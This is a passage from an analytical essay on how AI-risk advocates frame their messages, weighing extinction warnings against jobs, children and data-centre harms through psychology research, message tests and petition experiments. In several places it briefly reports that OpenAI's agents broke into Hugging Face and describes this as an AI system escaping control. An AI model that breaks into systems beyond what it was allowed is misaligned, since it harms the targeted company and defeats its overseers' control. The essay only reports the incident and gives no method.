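Politicians did more, although not all of it was in response to Coxon. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence on the day of the resignation, so the posts can't have prompted it. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a similar ban by September 11. Another Labour MP, Darren Jones, was more clearly responding to the warnings when he wrote to the prime minister that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. By October 9, more than 70 MPs and peers had urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban. Fewer people had joined this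 call than the 93 who had signed ControlAI's milder statement by May, but a ban is a much bigger request.

None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Sobel's bill had little chance of passing without government support. The British government had also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI, which is similar to the "off-switch" that MIRI treats as its less dramatic request.

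After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the American midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, a new federal regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, notes that the Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee. The bills would halt training runs above 10²⁵ computing operations until the government had a system for reviewing safety. GPT-4 had probably passed that level by 2023. In the same elections, voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and the strain on infrastructure.

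## Why do others start with jobs, children and other proximate harms?

The people who voted to restrict data centres in November 2026 were motivated by their electricity bills and didn't need an opinion about superintelligence. Advocates who start with proximate harms want to build on that kind of motive, though many of them are as worried about extinction as MIRI is. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. But when they wrote in November 2025, three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, and they doubt that repeating the warnings would help.

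They want campaigners to begin with harms people already recognise, then press for rules strong enough to cover the worst dangers too (whether the rules would actually cover them is a separate question). They offer three psychological reasons why the public doesn't respond to talk of extinction: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with things unconnected to their own lives. They concede that they inferred all this from research on other subjects, not from experiments on AI messages.

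### Thoughts of death

The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed *terror management theory* in 1986. They argued that people would find the knowledge of their own death unbearable without some protection. People get that protection by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation, and by feeling that they are valuable members of it. A reminder of death should therefore make them cling harder to those beliefs.

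In the first experiment, published in 1989, judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had just written about their own death set it at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers proposed that thinking about death had made the judges defend their moral code. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Registered Replication Report* that the study was tiny and that some later ones had as few as 17 participants.

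Trippenbach and colleagues apply the theory to the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They expect it to catch people's attention but then trigger psychological defences that lead most people to dismiss it. Advocates may not expect this reaction because they joined the cause in response to a warning of mortal danger. The paper suggests that advocates are unusual in being able to dwell on extinction and still function, and that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of it.

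*Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains that the theory describes two kinds of defence. While people are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away or deny that they are at risk, for example by turning off a news report about the pandemic. They defend their worldview later, once the thought has left their conscious mind. The greatest risk to an AI campaign is that people push the thought away, but the judges and the participants in most of the well-known experiments were defending their worldview.

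People can defend their worldview without rejecting a warning about AI. If the theory is right, having just thought about death might make a patriot more eager to beat China to superintelligence and a churchgoer more hostile to the people trying to build it.

Several attempts to repeat the experiments have failed. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a classic study with 2,220 people in 21 laboratories and could not reproduce its result, with or without help from the original researchers. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report five more failures. They had people write about their own death, do an unrelated task for a few minutes and then rate the writer of an essay criticising the United States. According to the theory, these people should have judged the writer more harshly than a control group, but the pooled results showed no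 significant difference.

One of those five studies was meant to come close to the case of AI by testing whether thinking about the end of humanity provokes the same defence as thinking about one's own death. The researchers did not pursue the question, because thinking about one's own death had not provoked the defence.

Reviews of the whole literature support the theory slightly more. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found an average correlation of 0.35 between a reminder of death and the predicted reaction. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, examined at least 643 studies and concluded that some of the effects are real but many may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, about half the earlier figure. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that Chen and Benjamin's review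 may discredit the theory entirely. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, examined the narrower prediction that people reminded of death follow whatever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but after corrections for publication bias, estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

A more modest part of the theory has held up. In 22 laboratories, Rife and colleagues asked people to write about either death or dental pain and then do a word puzzle, which for some meant completing fragments such as "COFF_ _". Writing about death made people more likely to think of death-related words ("coffin" rather than "coffee"), especially when the puzzle came straight afterwards. The experiment did not test whether it also made them defensive.

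The theory is too shaky to support the claim that most of the public can't listen to talk of extinction. It is still plausible that some people change the subject when a friend brings it up, as they do when asked whether they have made a will. The newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk were evidently able to listen, although people who can't bear the subject presumably didn't attend.

### Exponential growth

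Suppose an AI system can do an hour of human work on its own in January, and a new one can do two hours in May. Someone who expects a gain of one hour every four months will predict seven hours two years after January. If the figure instead doubles every four months, it will double six times in those two years and reach 64 hours. People tend to predict linear growth even when growth is exponential, which psychologists call *exponential growth bias*.

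In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing pollution figures and asked them to predict a later value. Their guesses were far too low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite newer research in which educated people made the same mistake even though they knew about the bias. They think this bias weakens scenarios such as *AI 2027*, because the later months feel unrealistic to a reader who extrapolates in a straight line.

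This finding is much more robust than those on terror management, and there is no obvious reason it would hold for pollution but not for AI. But it isn't enough to support the paper's argument. Readers may find *AI 2027* hard to believe because they doubt that progress will keep accelerating, not because they miscalculate where acceleration would lead. People can also be alarmed without extrapolating correctly, since most Americans already think AI is developing too fast.

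The bias also affects messages about jobs, because people who underestimate how quickly AI will improve will also underestimate how soon it could do their work. This is a reason to talk about jobs that have already been lost, but not to choose warnings about future unemployment over warnings about extinction.

An advocate can partly get round the problem with careful wording. In a 2020 experiment on infectious disease, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when they heard how long cases took to double than when they heard a growth rate. "It doubles every four months" may therefore work better than a percentage growth rate.

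### No link to one's own life

In 1977 the psychologist Timothy Rogers and colleagues showed students adjectives and asked a question about each one, such as whether it rhymed with another word or whether it described the student. The students later remembered more of the words they had compared with themselves. Many studies have since confirmed this *self-reference effect*.

Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has experienced an attack by "swarms of nanomachines", one of the paper's examples. They discuss Adam Raine, an American teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Google searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero for years but rose when the press covered AI and suicide that month.

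The paper explains part of this reaction by the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. According to the paper, this habit may also lead people to believe such deaths are more common than they are. An advocate who uses Raine's story is therefore also relying on a bias, and she should be careful not to imply that such deaths are more common than she can show.

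The original experiment measured memory for adjectives, which is far removed from politics, and people can remember a message without acting on it. Extinction is also about as personal as a subject can be, because listeners and their children would die, but they have nothing in their experience to compare it with.

*The Day After* looks like a counterexample, since the film moved people with a nuclear war that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that by 1983 everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a good answer, and it implies that warnings about losing control of AI should become more effective once people have seen something like it happen.

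The paper has some direct evidence that talk of extinction puts people off, from a message test in which existential risk came last of six themes. But the test can't show whether the theme did badly because of death, exponential growth or distance from daily life, or just because those particular messages were badly written.

### Getting politicians to care

The political argument for leading with proximate harms could be right even if all the psychological arguments are wrong. Politicians spend their limited time on issues that might lose them votes and leave the rest largely to lobbyists, and the AI industry can afford many lobbyists. Its allies also fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that can spend without limit on American elections. According to Transformer, by spring 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million.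 Advocates can't match that, so they need voters who care enough to vote against politicians who help the industry.

AI ranked low among people's concerns in Seismic's 2025 survey, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried about their child becoming romantically attached to an AI. People in the foundation's focus groups talked a lot about respect and about being replaceable, so they weren't only afraid of losing their wages. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people experience AI as one of many things making life more pressured and less stable. If they're right, a campaigner can start with a mother's worry about her family's income, which already ranks near the top of people's concerns, without having to persuade her that AI matters more.

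The paper's model is the environmental movement, in which separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into a single cause. The paper presents this as a helpful comparison, not a prediction.

Concern about jobs may be harder to use than these figures suggest. In the focus groups, people who cared deeply about their work rarely saw AI's threat to it as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. An advocate who opens with unemployment still has to convince them that the government could do something about it. Harm to children may be easier to present as a political matter, because many respondents had already blamed social media companies for harm, and parents can't fix a badly designed chatbot themselves.

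### A march and a petition

Some advocates of this approach point to how many people take part. PauseAI's London march in February 2026, its largest until then, drew about 300 people. In the same period, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Elsewhere in the United States, so many residents came to discuss data centres that officials had to hold the meetings outdoors. More than 800 local groups in 49 states were fighting such projects.

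The first two figures shouldn't be compared, because signing a petition takes a minute while a march takes up most of a Saturday. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence drew more than 100,000 signatures, far more than the Pennsylvania petition, although the call mentions extinction only in its preamble. Selection is also a problem, because people retell the story of the meeting that had to move outdoors and forget the one where a developer got permission in front of six residents.

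It is fairer to compare marches with meetings, and the data centre meetings still draw far more people, even though London has a population of about nine million. But a planning dispute has advantages unrelated to the type of harm. It has a site, a date and a handful of local officials who can reject the project. The people who would live next to the building already know one another, and fifty of them might change the decision. Someone who marches against superintelligence is asking governments and companies in several countries to change course, and one more marcher makes almost no difference.

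People have fought landfill sites near their homes for decades without ever marching about national waste policy. The gap in turnout may therefore be due more to the appeal of local fights that people can win than to extinction as a subject. Comparing two national marches with the same organisers and publicity, one about AI taking jobs and the other about extinction, would help test this.

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, offers another explanation for small protests, saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". A San Francisco march against the AI race in March 2026 suggests that the organisers were also drawing on a small and rather technical crowd. Transformer put attendance at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. One of them carried a sign reading "MAY YOUR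 GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke that requires knowing that GPUs are the chips used to train AI.

The residents may also be satisfied if the company builds in the next county, which would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence. But advocates of any kind could learn from the fact that many people who would never attend a PauseAI march will give up an evening to oppose an AI company they think they can beat.

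### Who should be in the movement?

An essay in Transformer argues that the movement's main problem is that it has so few ordinary members. It says people in AI safety deliberately kept the public out for years, because they preferred private access to officials and feared that attention would start a race to build superintelligence. If hardly anyone was trying to organise the public, the lack of a mass movement is weak evidence that people had heard about extinction and turned away, which undermines one of the claims in Trippenbach and colleagues' paper.

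John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, worries mainly about extinction but tells Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The Transformer essay describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the neighbourhood school, and one child spends hours on ChatGPT while another thinks of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman wants a movement that welcomes all of them. He also wants regular people to make the case in their own communities, where they already know how people talk.

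Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people who complain about jobs or surveillance may well believe in Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, but are talking about what they feel now. Others think the danger of extinction is nonsense, or that talking about it is free advertising for AI companies. They won't join a movement devoted to extinction risk, but they might join one that also campaigned on chatbots and wages.

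The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, also wants to start with everyday life, but for a different reason. The institute's *A Roadmap for Action* says the best-known accounts of AI risk, about existential danger or technical bias, are often disconnected from "people's material realities". It recommends campaigning on data centres, and on companies that use AI to set prices and wages from people's personal data. Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, says government policy won't change unless people build power from below, and that AI has to come across as something "affecting people's material lives, not as this abstract tech thing over there".

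AI Now treats these harms as its main concern, whereas Sherman treats them as an indirect way to address extinction risk. The two could easily work together on a bill about chatbots and children. They might disagree about what to do once it passed, because Sherman would still be afraid of extinction and AI Now would want to move on to wages. Kak seems well aware of this difficulty. A broad coalition helped defeat a 2025 proposal to stop American states from regulating AI, and in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* she remarks that it is easy to agree on what everyone opposes and harder to say what they want.

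Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement is a mistake. He told Transformer he fears that a movement that took on every concern about AI would drop existential risk. Crowds might rally for a halt to data centres, but that isn't necessarily a good policy. He thinks the field's best assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could damage both. McCoy replies that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that whoever has organised voters behind them will shape it.

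PauseAI US tries to avoid the problem by letting anyone join for any reason, provided they agree with the group's proposed solutions, as its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer. A nurse worried about her job and a programmer worried about extinction can march for the same pause. This seems a sensible answer to Leicht, but it limits how large the movement can grow, since the nurse may only want a guarantee that her hospital won't replace her.

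### After the break-in

In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, argued that movements often come together around a shocking event and that AI had not yet had one. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People who prefer to lead with existential risk can now reply that loss of control has a concrete example. Seismic ran its message test nine months before the break-in, so its result may be out of date.

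This reply fits Trippenbach and colleagues' own account of *The Day After* fairly well, and Engagious' focus groups and September's jump in salience give it some support. But the victim of the break-in was a software company most people had never heard of, and nobody lost a job or a child. The incident makes it easier to imagine AI systems escaping control, but it doesn't make that fear part of anyone's daily life, as a father's worry about his daughter's chatbot already is.

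Social Change Lab also warned that a shocking event mostly amplifies an existing movement, as the Chernobyl disaster amplified opposition to nuclear power. There wasn't much of an AI movement to amplify. When PauseAI marched through London again in November 2026, four months after the break-in and two months after Coxon's resignation, the crowd was still in the hundreds.

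## Which messages move people when they are tested?

Turnout is a poor guide to which message works, because a march through London and a meeting about a data centre differ in many ways besides what the organisers say. A test can remove most of those differences by showing several messages to similar people under the same conditions. Two organisations have compared extinction with other AI risks this way, and extinction ranked last both times. Their results differ on what ranked first, and their methods leave some doubt about whether any of the messages would lead people to act.

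### Four messages at a time

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the American test in October 2025. The Seismic Foundation worked on it with Blue State, a campaign agency. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Over two days, 1,063 Americans took part online, and the researchers weighted their answers by age, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

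The method, *maximum difference scaling* or MaxDiff, makes people choose. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling of the four. Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 appearances, so any one message came up about 3.3 times per person (60 ÷ 18) and about 3,500 times in the whole survey. The simplest way to score a message is:

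> (times people picked it as best − times people picked it as worst) ÷ times it appeared

Suppose a message about jobs appeared 3,500 times, and people picked it as best 1,400 times and as worst 350 times. Its score would be 1,050 ÷ 3,500, or 0.30. A message about extinction that people picked as best 500 times and as worst 1,400 times would score −0.26. (The counts are hypothetical, and analysts often use a statistical model instead of this formula, but the logic is the same.)

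MaxDiff requires everyone to name one best and one worst message per question. This distinguishes between messages better than asking for ratings out of ten, since many people would give nearly everything an eight. It also helps account for some people being more generous raters than others.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so an advocate who talks about children seems less likely to weaken her case through poor wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. It came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups, so the abstract's claim that it came last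 "across all demographics" is an exaggeration.

One message lowered the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Trippenbach and colleagues classed it as storytelling, and they conclude that stating a tangible risk works better than telling a vivid story or appealing to consensus. But the message is a single sentence with no plot, and its speaker has no name, age or family, so it is weak evidence against stories like that of the Hugging Face break-in.

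It is better evidence of how much a theme's score can depend on wording. If two of a theme's messages score zero and the third scores −0.3, the theme averages −0.1, even though there may be nothing wrong with the subject. Each message appeared 3,500 times, so sampling error is a small problem, but three messages are a tiny sample of what could be said about extinction. The researchers acknowledge that they could test only a few messages and recommend testing many more.

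### What a ranking leaves out

MaxDiff scores always average zero, because every question produces one best and one worst message. Some messages will therefore score below zero even if all 18 are excellent. A negative score for extinction means that people usually found something else on the screen more compelling, not that the extinction messages put them off.

The scores don't measure how big the differences are in practice. If a message about jobs would get 10 people in 100 to phone a senator and a message about extinction would get nine, jobs would win every time the two appeared together, as long as everyone could sense the small difference. Jobs could also win every time even if neither message would get anyone to phone. The test can't distinguish these cases because it had no group that read no message and didn't measure opinions before and after.

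Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But respondents only judged the messages and were not given a petition to sign, and people are not always good judges of what would make them act.

Seeing four messages together may also have made the extinction message less convincing. A warning that AI could kill everyone might seem outlandish next to a sentence about layoffs, but more reasonable from a friend with ten minutes to explain it. The researchers think forced choices are realistic because people constantly set priorities. That seems true of a voter deciding which issue matters most, but less so of someone listening to one speaker.

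### Britain and the environment

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, designed its test to avoid some of these problems. In a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, it tested 11 arguments about AI's harms, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. According to the Lab's own short account, in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the argument about environmental harm increased people's willingness to act the most. The argument about job losses ranked much lower, even though people mention job losses more than any other harm when unprompted. Extinction ranked last.

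The Lab's account doesn't include scores, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur new to the field, does. It dates the trial to March 2026 and says the Lab registered its plan in advance. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The post is not fully reliable on other people's research, since it describes one of Trippenbach and colleagues' three psychological barriers as the lack of a hero or a victim to rescue, when they wrote about the lack of a link to one's own life. But it ranks the messages in the same order as the Lab does.

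An index like this can make a small difference look large, so a score of 14 out of 100 may be less bad than it sounds. The index appears to set the best argument at 100 and score the others relative to it. Extinction came last with 14, so zero must stand for something other than the worst argument, perhaps a control group that read something unrelated. If so, the text about extinction raised people's willingness to act about one-seventh as much as the text about the environment.

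The index puts the extinction text's effect at one-seventh of the environmental text's, but it doesn't measure how large either effect was. If the environmental text raised willingness by a full point on a seven-point scale, the extinction text raised it by only 0.14 points, and it would be a mistake for a campaigner to ignore the gap. If the environmental text raised it by only 0.1 points, the index would be the same, but the gap would be less than a tenth of a point and too small to matter much.

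The trial also offered people a real petition calling for AI regulation, and more than a quarter of them signed it. Signing is much better evidence than people's predictions of what they might do. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether any particular argument persuaded people to sign or whether they would have signed anyway. The groups may also have been too small to reveal differences between the arguments. If the Lab divided people evenly among 11 arguments and a control text, each group had about 290 members. With a quarter of people signing, the rates in two groups that size would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

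Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, according to the post. People were also more willing to act if they thought the harm was happening now or were concerned for others. These are correlations, because the Lab could randomly assign texts but not feelings. People who already wanted to act may have been quicker to get angry. Still, a company that takes a town's water understandably makes people angrier than a possible superintelligence does. MIRI's film *Do not accept*, which features companies that break their promises, may be better at provoking anger about extinction than an abstract warning.

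Climate Emergency Fund is one of the Lab's recent funders, as the Lab disclosed in a grant application on Manifund, a website for charitable funding. According to ZNetwork, the fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The ZNetwork article cites the trial as a reason for other funders to support campaigns against data centres. These interests are a reason to want the raw differences before spending money on the strength of an index, though they are no reason to think the Lab got its result wrong. The Lab registered its plan in advance, which is a protection against that.

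### A script and six policies

Engagious ran focus groups with a narrower aim, to find a single script arguing for AI regulation that would work on conservatives and liberals of both sexes. The firm expected that talking about present-day concerns first would give it the credibility to bring up catastrophe. The script promotes a particular list of policies, so it would be useful to know the client, but the firm's summary doesn't name one.

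There were six proposals. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks. AI companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" to turn off an AI in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

The July groups supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is less surprising than it sounds, because people can have reasons to support them that are unrelated to losing control of AI. A conservative who distrusts China has reason to support export controls, and a woman whose electricity bill has gone up has reason to want a say over data centres. Most people would assume a dangerous machine already had a kill switch. Support might depend more on worry about catastrophe for a policy that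 required people to give something up, such as a halt to the development of better AI.

The Hugging Face story in the August script succeeded in making people worry, but it may have added little to conservatives' support for the six policies. They had already supported those policies in July, when the case for worrying about catastrophe had not convinced them. The story might have made people care more about the policies, or made them more willing to call someone about them, but a focus group with no follow-up can't establish that.

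Engagious also made smaller changes between rounds. The claim that AI is making people dumber did badly in July, because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. In August the firm said instead that AI is dehumanising, which did much better, especially with liberals. The August script also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *Maximum Overdrive*. Engagious thinks the admission gave people a familiar reference point. Some liberals, though, doubted that the government could enforce the new rules, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

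The pro-AI script that the groups found hard to believe may have failed partly because its promises were so sweeping. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a study by the consultancy Teneo of how to win the public argument for AI in Britain, supports that guess. Its survey of 2,004 adults, with a randomised control design, found that a modest promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service was more powerful than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society.

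If grand promises and grand warnings about AI both fail to move people, fear of death may not be the main problem with talk of extinction. People may find it hard to connect any sweeping claim about the future of humanity with their daily lives. This favours Trippenbach and colleagues' argument about distance from daily life over their argument about death, although Teneo tested hopes rather than fears, and the two could fail for different reasons.

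### Why jobs won in one test and not the other

The Seismic and Social Change Lab results disagree less than they appear to. Each test left out a theme that did very well in the other. Seismic had no messages about the environment, and the Lab's trial, according to the LessWrong post, did not cover children and AI companions. Messages about jobs beat messages about extinction in both. It is quite possible that Americans would also have preferred a message about data centres if Seismic had offered one, since 71% told Gallup this year that they would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant.

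Differences between the two countries probably explain some of the gap in results. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and living costs made messages about jobs especially compelling to Americans in October 2025. Americans who lose their jobs often lose their health insurance too, while British workers keep access to the National Health Service. The British have also campaigned on the environment for decades, so they already know how to respond to a problem like AI's water use, but may have no idea how to respond to superintelligence.

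The outcomes also differ, because Americans compared messages with one another, while the British reported how willing they were to act. People in Seismic's focus groups often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Someone who thinks this could still find a message about layoffs the most compelling, which would raise jobs in the American ranking but not in the British one. So jobs may be the AI risk that most people find compelling and still be a mediocre reason to campaign.

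Timing could also have affected both results. The LessWrong post reports that anger about child safety surged in written comments to the Lab during the week the outcry peaked over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that people had used to make fake nude images. The arguments might have ranked differently a month later. More importantly, both tests took place before the Hugging Face break-in gave advocates a real example of AI escaping control.

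Even so, two organisations in two countries used different methods, and both found that extinction messages performed worst. This is fairly good evidence that a short written warning about extinction, without a recent incident to support it, moved the public less than a short warning about a harm closer to their everyday lives. Extinction does not appear to have come first in any published test comparing such messages.

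The results don't show that messages about extinction would do worse than others for every policy. The Lab's petition asked for AI regulation, which anyone with any complaint about AI can sign. In the Oxford dissertation on fear and hope, people who read the frightening article supported a pause more than readers of the other articles did, but they didn't show more support for a regulator. An argument about water use might get more signatures than one about extinction on a petition for regulation, but far fewer on a petition to ban superintelligence. Nobody has run that comparison, and MIRI and ControlAI want something much closer to the ban.

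### Liking a message, agreeing with it and acting on it

Campaigners reading these studies need to know which outcome each one measured. A *preference* is a judgement about the message, such as picking it as the most compelling of four. An *attitude* is what someone thinks about the subject after reading the message, such as how strongly they support independent testing. An *action* is something they do, such as signing a petition with their real name. Recent experiments suggest that preferences and attitudes are poor predictors of action.

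The largest of these used chatbots. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether research on how AI affects people's attitudes is a guide to what AI can get them to do. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model either argued for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or discussed a neutral topic. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the campaign and clicked the button.

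The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the conversation that changed more minds showed no clear tendency to produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither was statistically different from zero.

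Information is the clearest example. In the first experiment, when the researchers told the model to fill the conversation with facts about the issue, support for the petition rose by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the other conversations. But the factual conversations raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the factual conversation was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. People who felt they had learned a lot changed their minds more but were no more likely to sign.

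Fifteen versions in the first experiment and eight in the second are very few for estimating a correlation. By a standard calculation, the true value could be anything from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first and as high as 0.8 in the second. The eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The experiments don't establish whether the two effects are related, but they do show that a researcher can't safely infer one from the other.

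They also found that the conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, and increased signing mostly among people who had. This matters for AI because so many people already support regulating it. *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,774 adults, finds that the British public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation of AI, and American polls are similar. A message can't raise agreement by much when nearly everyone agrees, so a study that measures agreement may find little difference between a good message and a dull one. Advocates would learn more from studying what people who already agree do after hearing a message.

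One of the eight petitions was about nuclear disarmament, and the researchers describe the results as fairly consistent across petitions. So a subject that involves mass death doesn't seem to stop people from signing, at least after seven minutes with a patient and well-informed advocate. We can't infer from this whether the model talked about annihilation or about the cost of submarines.

### What climate campaigners learned

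Climate researchers have studied the same problem with *megastudies*, which test many messages at once on the same outcomes. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a megastudy of 59,440 people in 63 countries. They tested 11 interventions suggested by experts, and the results differed for each of the four outcomes they measured.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
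|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in time and place | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information online | Alarming text meant to provoke negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting | None | No intervention raised it, and several lowered it |

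The alarming text increased sharing, but it was one of the messages that lowered people's effort on the tree-planting task, so the advice to climate campaigns would have depended on which outcome a researcher measured.

Extinction messages could easily follow a similar pattern. *AI 2027* and Coxon's resignation posts spread very widely, as you would expect if people readily share frightening material. The sharing was valuable in Coxon's case because AI's salience jumped. But it doesn't show that the same material would persuade anyone to spend a Saturday knocking on doors.

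In a later megastudy, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues tested 17 interventions on about 31,000 Americans and measured public, political and financial advocacy for climate action. The most consistently effective intervention was a message that people could succeed together and that taking part would make them feel good. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Appeals to purity and sanctity also did well, even with Republicans. That result is more encouraging for moral reframing than the climate experiment that found no benefit from matching the message to the reader.

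Social Change Lab found something similar when it studied protest rights instead of AI. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 3,493 British adults were given either one of five texts defending the right to protest or an unrelated text. All five made people's attitudes more favourable than the unrelated text did. A text about companies using the courts to shut down protests changed attitudes to the current restrictions the most, mainly by making people angry. Only the text about successful protests, such as campaigns to save a hospital's emergency department or a library, got more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP. That text had the smallest effect on attitudes.

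Clicks rose by two percentage points, or 20,000 people if a million read the text. That is small, but the study improves on Seismic's test in one way. It used more than 30 texts for each approach, so one badly written sentence could not ruin the result for a whole theme. It also complicates the Lab's own finding about anger and AI. Anger may work well for getting people to disapprove of a company and say they are willing to act, while a belief that they can win does more to get them to click.

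People campaigning against data centres have many victories to describe. ZNetwork tells the story of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people where Meta wanted to build a data centre that would use at least twice as much electricity as the town. The council approved it in December 2021. Residents kept objecting, a party opposed to the project won a majority on the council, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of land that Meta needed, and by July 2022 the company had given up. Readers in towns with similar plans can learn from this roughly what to do.

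Campaigners against superintelligence have fewer stories like that, but they could describe how ControlAI's small team got 125 British politicians to sign its statement. Nobody has tested whether this story would move people more than another warning. Campaigners can't use the individual-victim experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* to choose between the two, because it measured how concerned people were.

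Advocates may also be arguing too much about themes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, including emotional appeals, asking people to imagine regretting inaction, helping them plan when and how to act, and starting with a small request before making a bigger one. All eight increased petition signing by 16 to 24 points, and a combination of them all did best. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to have the conversation at all. They paid participants to stay and talk, which campaigners can rarely do, and signing a petition is easier than most of what campaigners need. The study also varied the style of persuasion, not the harm discussed, so it doesn't show that messages about extinction would work as well as messages about jobs. Still, if requests in every style raise signing by at least 16 points, advocates might do better to spend less time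 choosing between themes such as jobs and children and more time asking people to sign.

### The missing experiment

The LessWrong post notes that nobody has run a representative experiment in the United States to test which AI harms cause people to act. In such an experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to read about jobs, children, data centres, extinction or something unrelated, using many texts for each subject. The texts about extinction would include the Hugging Face break-in. Everyone could then sign either of two real petitions, one for independent safety testing and one for a ban on superintelligence. Months later, the researchers would check who had taken any other action.

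Detecting small differences between messages requires a large sample. In its Manifund application, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for message experiments in Britain and the United States, each with about 1,600 people and eight versions of the text. Experiments of that size are cheap and can detect large effects. But if a quarter of people would sign anyway, detecting a two-percentage-point difference between two texts takes about 7,500 people per group. Five groups would need nearly 40,000 people, more than ten times the number in the Lab's British trial.

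## Does concern about one kind of AI risk carry over to the other?

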